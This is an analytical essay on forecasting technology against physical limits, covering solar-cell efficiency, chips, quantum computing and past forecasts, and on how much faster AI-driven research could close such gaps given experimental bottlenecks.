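Solar cells have come very close to a physical limit that William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 for cells made of a single material. *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed* (Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues, 2019) sets out the assumptions. The cell absorbs every particle of light above a certain energy and none below it, and each absorbed particle frees exactly one electron. The freed electrons cool to the temperature of the cell. They can be lost only by emitting light, and the rest reach the contacts without resistance. Under these assumptions, the cell can convert at most 30% of the energy in light from an idealised Sun into electricity, or about 33% for sunlight at the ground.

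The best silicon cells of 1961 converted about 14% of sunlight into electricity, so the headroom was a factor of 2.1. *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency* (Bellini, 2026) reports that the record reached 28.29% in September 2026. *28.29%！隆基绿能晶硅电池转换效率再破世界纪录* (苏, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Shaanxi Daily, puts this at 96.2% of the theoretical maximum for silicon, which implies a maximum of 29.4% and a remaining headroom of 1.04. That maximum is below 33% partly because some electrons unavoidably pass their energy to other electrons instead of emitting light.

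Progress towards the limit was not steady. *Photonic Design* (2013) reports that the record for gallium arsenide, another cell material, stayed at 25.1% from 1990 to 2007. It traces the shortfall to light that the cell failed to emit. An ideal cell with nothing connected to it gives off as much light as it takes in, so a good solar cell also has to be a good light-emitting diode. If only a share $Q$ of the lost electrons produce light that escapes, the cell's voltage falls by

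$$\Delta V=\frac{kT}{q}\ln\frac{1}{Q}$$

where $q$ is the charge of an electron. At $Q$ = 1%, the loss is 0.12 volts, and at 20%, the figure Guillemoles and colleagues give for the record gallium arsenide cells, it is 0.04. The record on NLR's chart of the best cells is now 29.1%. In this case the theory behind the limit showed engineers what to fix.

Tandem cells can exceed the single-material limit because they stack two materials. The top layer uses the high-energy light, and the bottom layer uses some of what passes through. The theoretical maximum is about 45% for two layers, and *A new approach to simulation of limiting photoconversion efficiency* (2013) notes that it keeps rising with the number of layers. The record for silicon topped with a perovskite, a type of crystal that is cheap to make, rose from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5%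 efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). That leaves two-layer cells room to improve by a factor of about 1.27, while silicon alone has almost none.

These are records for laboratory cells. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists 35.2% for a tandem cell of one square centimetre but 29.4% for a full-size tandem panel. Efficiency has also been the smaller part of solar power's success. Panels have become several hundred times cheaper per watt since the mid-1970s, while the efficiency of the best silicon cells has not even doubled. A forecaster in 1975 who looked only at the Shockley–Queisser limit would have concluded, correctly, that efficiency could barely double, but might have missed the more important fall in price.

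### Fifty qubits by 2012

Some forecasts turn out right but late. ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), written by a panel of experts for an American government research agency, set the goal of building, by 2012, a quantum computer of about 50 physical qubits that corrected its own errors and was near the limit of what an ordinary computer could simulate. In 2004, the largest experiments used about seven qubits, and in most approaches researchers were still working on one. The panel knew of no physical barrier. Theorists had shown that, under certain assumptions, error correction would let a quantum computer run indefinitely once each operation was precise enough.

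IBM announced a 50-qubit processor in 2017, and in 2019 Google used 53 qubits for a calculation that it said was beyond any ordinary computer. The qubits were therefore five years late on an eight-year forecast. Error correction was delayed longer, since the panel wanted repeated correction of a single protected qubit by 2007 and experimenters first fully achieved it around 2021.

Markov blames such forecasts on people who assume solutions before anyone has developed them. That is a little unfair to the panel, which called its goal "a desired outcome, not a prediction". But the panel also wrote that it was realistic to predict small error-corrected machines within a decade, and it got that timing wrong.

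| Forecast | Limit assumed | Gap at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972: transistors can shrink about tenfold | Breakdown of insulation; uncontrolled current | 10 in length | Density is now 130 times the supposed maximum |
| About 2001: a 193-nanometre laser cannot print 65-nanometre features | Diffraction | About 2 in feature size | Chipmakers used it for even the finest layers down to the first "7-nanometre" chips |
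| 2001: no clear way to improve chips after 2016 | Atoms; quantum tunnelling | 7 in gate length | Density kept rising, but gates nearly stopped shrinking |
| 2001: processors at 28.8 gigahertz by 2016 | Switching speed of transistors | 17 | About 4 gigahertz |
| 1960s: 500 supersonic airliners by 1990 | None below orbital speed | 30 in speed | 14 Concordes in service, none after 2003 |
| 1974: 10,000 people in a space colony by 1988 | Strength of materials | About 3,000 in people living in space | About ten people in orbit |
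| 1961: at most 30% efficiency for a single-material solar cell | Shockley–Queisser limit | 2.1 | 28.29% for silicon; 35.5% for tandems |
| 2004: 50 qubits by 2012 | None known | About 7 | 50 qubits in 2017 |

### Why some gaps closed

Where gaps closed, revenue from each small improvement usually funded the next. Each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for its successor, and such sales also give an industry the production experience that Wright's law requires. In solar power, according to 苏's report, each extra percentage point of efficiency cuts costs by more than 5%. This is plausible for ordinary panels, since going from 20% to 21% yields 5% more electricity from the same glass, land and labour. By contrast, an airliner slightly faster than sound would have most of the disadvantages of supersonic flight and save little time. The builders of O'Neill's colony would have had to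 spend tens of billions of dollars before they had anything to sell.

Quantum computers are an exception, because they have earned little from customers. Governments and investors paid for the improvements instead. A gap can therefore close without sales if someone else keeps funding the work, but the forecaster then has to predict how long that funding will last.

Buyers also have to want improvement in the quantity that the limit applies to. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines a plane that would fly 15 to 20% faster, just below the speed of sound. The airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it and developed the 787, which flies at the usual speed on about 20% less fuel than the planes it replaced. Engineers kept improving airliners during the decades when speeds stayed flat, but the room left for faster flight didn't predict which improvements they would make.

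Cheap trials also help. The first perovskite solar cell, in 2009, converted 3.8% of the light into electricity, and the record for perovskite alone is now 28.0%. Silicon took about seventy years to make a similar gain, starting from 6%. Perovskite researchers could draw on what the field had learned from silicon, but they could also test ideas on tiny cells made with simple equipment. The record cell covers 0.05 square centimetres. Success at that size doesn't guarantee success at a larger one, and pv magazine reports only 19.3% for a perovskite panel of 0.72 square metres. Nobody could test a supersonic airliner or a space colony so cheaply. Even the nanofactory project, which needed only to place a few atoms, struggled because its researchers could not see whether a trial had worked.

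Processor speed shows that these conditions are not enough. Buyers wanted faster processors, sales of each faster chip funded the next, and trials cost the same as they did for denser chips. Speed still stalled because heat set a much tighter limit than the transistors did. Drag similarly limited the speed of airliners, and cosmic rays added to the cost of O'Neill's colony. A forecaster should therefore look for tighter limits before asking about markets.

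Supposed tighter limits can also be wrong. In 2023 Constantin described a scenario in which the speed of moving data in and out of memory limited AI training. Under that scenario, computing for the largest models could grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. By September 2026 it had already grown about 45-fold since GPT-4. The scenario assumed that memory would keep improving at its historical rate, but the speed of AI chips' memory increased faster than that, and companies trained on many more chips, each with its own memory. Constantin had listed ways around the problem and did not present the scenario as certain. It failed, as many supposed limits on chips have, because engineers changed the design it described.

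### Remembered successes

Famous cases are a biased sample. People still celebrate Feynman's estimate of how small writing could be because engineers later achieved much of what he described, while most failed proposals from 1959 are forgotten. Suppose a share $p$ of gaps eventually close, and people remember a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the ones that stay open. Among the remembered cases, the share that closed is

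$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

If only 20% of gaps close, but people remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, then 69% of the cases they remember will be successes.

The bias also makes scepticism look more foolish than it was. Writers like to quote experts who declared flight or smaller transistors impossible shortly before someone achieved them, but seldom quote the people who correctly doubted that thousands would be living in space by 1988.

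The best remedy is to score every item on a list of forecasts written down in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list and reported in 2002 that the panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both good and on time. Forecasts about computers and communications did much better, at about 80%, which Albright linked to the long, steady fall in the cost of the underlying technology. This fits the idea that a technology moves closer to its physical limits when each improvement pays for the next.

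Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) got a more encouraging result for forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, judging their overall accuracy to be quite high. Forecasts about information technology again did better than those about physical effects such as weapons. But in a 2019 review, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score and gave no probabilities, so we can learn little from them about how well people can forecast decades ahead.

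None of these studies selected forecasts by how far the technology was from a physical limit, so nobody knows how often large gaps have closed. Albright's result is the most useful starting point for a forecast several decades ahead, but it covers innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely. A capability known only to be physically possible probably has a lower chance of arriving by the forecast date.

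## Judging how much of the gap advanced AI could close

All of these past forecasts concerned technology that people would develop. If AI systems took over the research, the search for better designs could run much faster, and gaps that stayed open for decades might close sooner. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence (AI that surpasses every person at almost every mental task) to close many of the largest gaps quickly.

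### The inference from headroom

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human technology is far from the limits of what is possible, and that inventing things like molecular machines seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They also expect superintelligent machines to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. They conclude in *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligence could quickly develop technologies that would take people decades, centuries or millennia. They call their view of molecular machines a best guess, and say that their wider case about the danger of AI doesn't depend on it.

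Much present technology is far from its physical limits, though gas turbines and silicon solar cells are not. The inference that a superintelligence could close much of the gap depends more on another premise, that experiments would not slow it much. To a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's, a one-year experiment would seem to last 10,000 years. If an invention needs many such experiments in sequence, faster thinking soon stops helping.

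### How thinking could replace experiments

In "Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but they expect a superintelligence to find ways to wait less. It could find the answer in existing data, or use a simulation, as engineers do when they train robots in virtual worlds. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test. It could also build faster tools, for example by ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory.

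Einstein is their main example of how much a thinker can learn from little data. They say that eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919. They argue that the wait did not really delay progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted how far the Sun bends starlight and got half the right value. He corrected the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, without any new measurement of starlight, and this supports their point even better than their own version does. But astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit, and nobody has comparable data on how tools would behave inside a nanofactory.

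The Human Genome Project is weaker support. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. The researchers finished in 13 years for $2.7 billion, mapping most of the genome in the last two years. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a case of intelligent people noticing bottlenecks and removing them. However, finishing two years early is a speed-up of only 15%. The researchers would have saved far more time if they had started with their final methods and machines, but they had to develop those first.

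Designers can also skip a test by building a device that works whatever the test would have shown. In 1977, engineers launched a GPS test satellite whose clock could run with or without a correction for Einstein's relativity. This takes little extra work for a single yes-or-no question. But 30 such questions have about a billion combinations of answers, and if the answers affect one another, no single design is likely to work for all of them.

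### The case that knowledge takes trials

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but gradually. In slides for a talk, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend all day answering exam questions. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a product will be useful.

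Narayanan also argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, and he debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. The supposed limit is that an AI system has to fail at real tasks to learn from them. Developers have to wait for those failures, and few people want to be the ones a system practises on. Cotra replied that AI might learn general skills from games, computer code and simulations, where practice is easy, and then apply them elsewhere. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his view. They therefore disagree about whether such skills transfer, which experiments on AI systems can measure.

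Chemistry shows why simulation is a limited substitute for practice. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large group of atoms, so chemists use approximations, and good ones can take a supercomputer days or weeks. The Nanofactory Collaboration gave up on diamond because its experimenters couldn't image the surface, a problem its simulations could not have revealed.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make an economic version of the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They went through a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that only about a fifth of the growth in American output per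 hour since 1988 came from research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

The list of tasks is good evidence that research requires physical work as well as thinking, although robots could eventually do the physical work. The growth figure is weaker evidence about how much room is left for improvement, because it measures how much research added to the economy when people did it at the usual pace, not how quickly a much larger research effort could develop one particular machine.

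Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil and Barnett, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that calling the coming change an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that cars, aircraft and electricity became safe because people tested successive versions in the real world and corrected them. They are writing about safety, but the same process made these technologies more capable.

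Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would treat slow experiments as an engineering problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, quotes their prediction that such an AI would "use its very first experiments to build faster laboratories and faster tools". Kraus agrees that such methods could speed up research enormously, but doubts that inventing microscopic factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Neither side has measured how much experimental time a particular technology needs, so it helps to work out how much the answer matters.

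### The bottleneck sum

Suppose a project would take people $T_0$ years, and a share $s$ of that time goes on laboratory work that nobody can shorten. If AI does the rest $k$ times as fast, the project takes

$$T=T_0\left(s+\frac{1-s}{k}\right)$$

If a ten-year project consists of 30% laboratory work and 70% thinking, an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human would cut the seven years of thinking to about six hours. The three years of laboratory work would remain, so even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only about 3.3 times as fast.

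| Share of laboratory time | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 10,000 times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 years | 5 weeks | 100 times |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1 year | 10 times |
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 6.4 years | 6 years | 1.7 times |

The boldest forecasts require unavoidable experiments to make up a very small share of the time people would need. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's view that AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two of taking over research. If people would need a century to develop such a technology, AI could do it in two years only if the unavoidable experiments took no more than 2% of that century. For a technology that would take people a thousand years, the limit would be 0.2%.

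Running trials in parallel can shorten the laboratory time itself. Suppose the three years consist of 12 rounds of three months, and each round is a yes-or-no test that determines what to test next. The laboratory could run the first test together with both possible second tests, completing two rounds in three months with three trials. Covering $d$ rounds at once takes $2^d-1$ trials.

| Trials at once | Rounds | Laboratory time |
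|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 years |
| 3 | 6 | 18 months |
| 15 | 3 | 9 months |
| 4,095 | 1 | 3 months |

Parallel trials therefore help a lot if tests are cheap and have few possible outcomes. With ten outcomes per test instead of two, covering all 12 rounds at once would take about 110 billion trials. The method also fails if each test needs something the previous test produced, such as a new material or a better microscope.

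A superintelligence could skip trials by predicting their results. If it predicted each of the 12 results with 90% accuracy and built the final machine without any tests, it would have a 28% chance of getting everything right. At 99% accuracy, the chance would be 89%. Better thinking can therefore replace experiments only where existing knowledge supports very accurate predictions.

### How well one can replace the other

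Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. At 1 or more, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In the standard formula, if experiments account for a share $s$ of progress at the present mix and $\sigma$ is below 1, unlimited thinking can speed up research by at most

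$$s^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The bottleneck sum is the case where $\sigma$ is 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up if experiments account for 30% | If they account for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 120 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 51,000 times | 510 times |

Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's disagreement with their critics depends on this number. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 and conclude that, at this level, runaway improvement in AI software would stall after less than a tenfold gain. But the estimate is for workers and equipment in American factories. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and there is no obvious reason for chemistry or chipmaking to have the same value.

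Patel offered some evidence for a higher number. By Patel's account, AI researchers surveyed by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. If experiments account for 30% of progress, that implies an elasticity of about 0.94, which would allow an enormous speed-up. Erdil objected that a researcher who lost most of their computers would still benefit from everyone else's experiments, so the guesses are little help in predicting what would happen if the whole field lost most of its computers. The objection is strong, because a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else could not borrow their results.

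### Believed and proved limits in mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it shows what AI can do when research requires almost nothing but thinking. AI has found faster algorithms than most experts thought possible, so limits in computer science may be less final than they seem.

Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about $n^2$ steps. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Within a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, found a method that takes about $n^{1.58}$ steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured a new limit of about $n\log n$ steps, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*.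 Harvey noted that month that experts had widely believed $n\log n$ was the best possible.

None of these algorithms broke a law of mathematics. Experts had believed in the limits because many clever people had failed to beat them. A proved limit is different, because it rules out every method of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. For example, a list of 1,000 items could be in any of 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and comparing two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders in the worst case. Even a superintelligence that sorted only by comparing items therefore could not guarantee to sort the list in fewer than 8,530 comparisons ($\log_2(1{,}000!)$, rounded up).

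Even a proved limit has assumptions. The proved limit on sorting speed assumes that the program works by comparing items, so it doesn't apply to a program that sorts exam papers by putting each one straight into a box for its mark.

In November 2026 OpenAI also replaced a believed limit with a proved one. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had seemed to need about $n\log n$ operations. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ in the standard model, where an algorithm may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For a million numbers, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the believed limit was too high by a factor of about 4.5, well under one order of magnitude. The formulas leave out constant factors, which can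 make a theoretically faster algorithm slower on any input people actually use.

For a forecaster, a believed limit on an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that AI will stop there. But breaking such a limit doesn't show that large gains were possible beyond it. Davidson and colleagues base the 12 orders of magnitude they expect from AI software on a comparison with human learning, so these results neither confirm nor refute their estimate.

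### From set problems to open research

AI also does very well on physics problems that someone has already defined. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

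Models do less well on open-ended work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

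Closing a physical gap needs both skills. Once someone has chosen a tool for placing carbon atoms, calculating the strength of its bonds is a defined problem. Deciding to abandon diamond for silicon because nobody can see the surface is closer to the work on which the models fell short. Still, models that average 82% on such work are useful to a research team, and the field changes a lot in a year. Epoch AI's result applies to the models of late 2026, not to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

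### Results from laboratories

Protein design gives the best evidence that computation can replace physical trials. In 2022, Cao and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory reported testing 15,000 to 100,000 designs for each of about a dozen targets to find small proteins that would stick to them. In 2023, the same laboratory's AI program RFdiffusion needed only 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% worked. The number of trials per target fell by two to three orders of magnitude in about a year. Better prediction made the difference, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But the program had learned from a public database of well over 100,000 protein structures, which experimenters had spent half a century measuring.

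A protein that sticks to its target is also far from being a medicine. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a lung disease and to design a drug for that target, rentosertib, in about 18 months. Insilico published results from a 71-patient trial in June 2025, more than four years after choosing the molecule, and the drug still needed larger trials. Doing both the target search and the design instantly would have saved only those 18 months out of about six years.

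Materials research has a similar imbalance. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 381,000 new stable crystals, of which other researchers had independently made 736. The same year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, with AI choosing the recipes. At that rate, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make all of GNoME's crystals, while 1,000 laboratories would need about five months. But faster synthesis helps little without a reliable way to identify what was made. Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's results in 2024 and concluded that it had made no new materials, largely because the analysis had mistaken disordered versions of known compounds for new ones.

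A later experiment used parallel trials more successfully. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making protein outside living cells in six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. The experiment shows that AI can plan thousands of trials at once and learn from them, which shortens the laboratory time in the bottleneck sum. The saving was useful but much less than an order of magnitude.

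AI has so far made only small improvements to the design of chips. Google says its AlphaChip program arranged parts of one of its recent AI chips so that the wires were about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Igor Markov, whose review sorted the limits on computing, has disputed the original evidence for the program. Even if all of a chip's energy went into charging its wires, a 6% saving would be tiny compared with the 200-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS chips. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve helped existing machines run better without improving their transistors. It found a better way to schedule work across the company's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of its computing power, and it sped up one important piece of AI software by 23%.

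### Estimating the trials for a particular gap

Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI workers can do, and then estimating how long they would need. For example, a forecaster could assume a billion AI workers, each as good as the best human experts. If these workers could build molecular machines within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, smarter workers might still succeed, but the forecaster would know which abilities that would require.

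The time that one trial takes is a good place to start, because it varies so much.

| Technology | What one full trial involves | Rough time for one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Running a program or checking a proof | Seconds to months |
| Proteins | Making the protein and measuring it | A week or more |
| Chips | Taking a batch through the factory | About three months |
| Medicines | Treating patients and following their health | Months to years |
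| Probes at half the speed of light | Flying to the nearest star and sending back a signal | Nearly 13 years |

Physics sets the time in the last row, so no amount of intelligence could shorten a full test flight. Engineers would have to rely on shorter flights and tests of separate parts. By contrast, AI can try thousands of algorithms in a day, so the software gap is the one faster thinking is most likely to narrow quickly.

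Chips fall between these extremes. Suppose that making CMOS chips 200 times as efficient would take 30 rounds of factory trials, about four for each doubling. At three months a round, the trials alone would take seven and a half years, about half the 15 years needed at the faster of the past trends. To finish sooner, AI would have to reduce the number of rounds or shorten each one. Better simulations could replace some rounds, and chipmakers can already rush urgent batches through the factory. The figure of 30 is an assumption, but engineers could count the rounds that past generations of chips needed, which would give a forecaster a firmer basis than the size of the gap.
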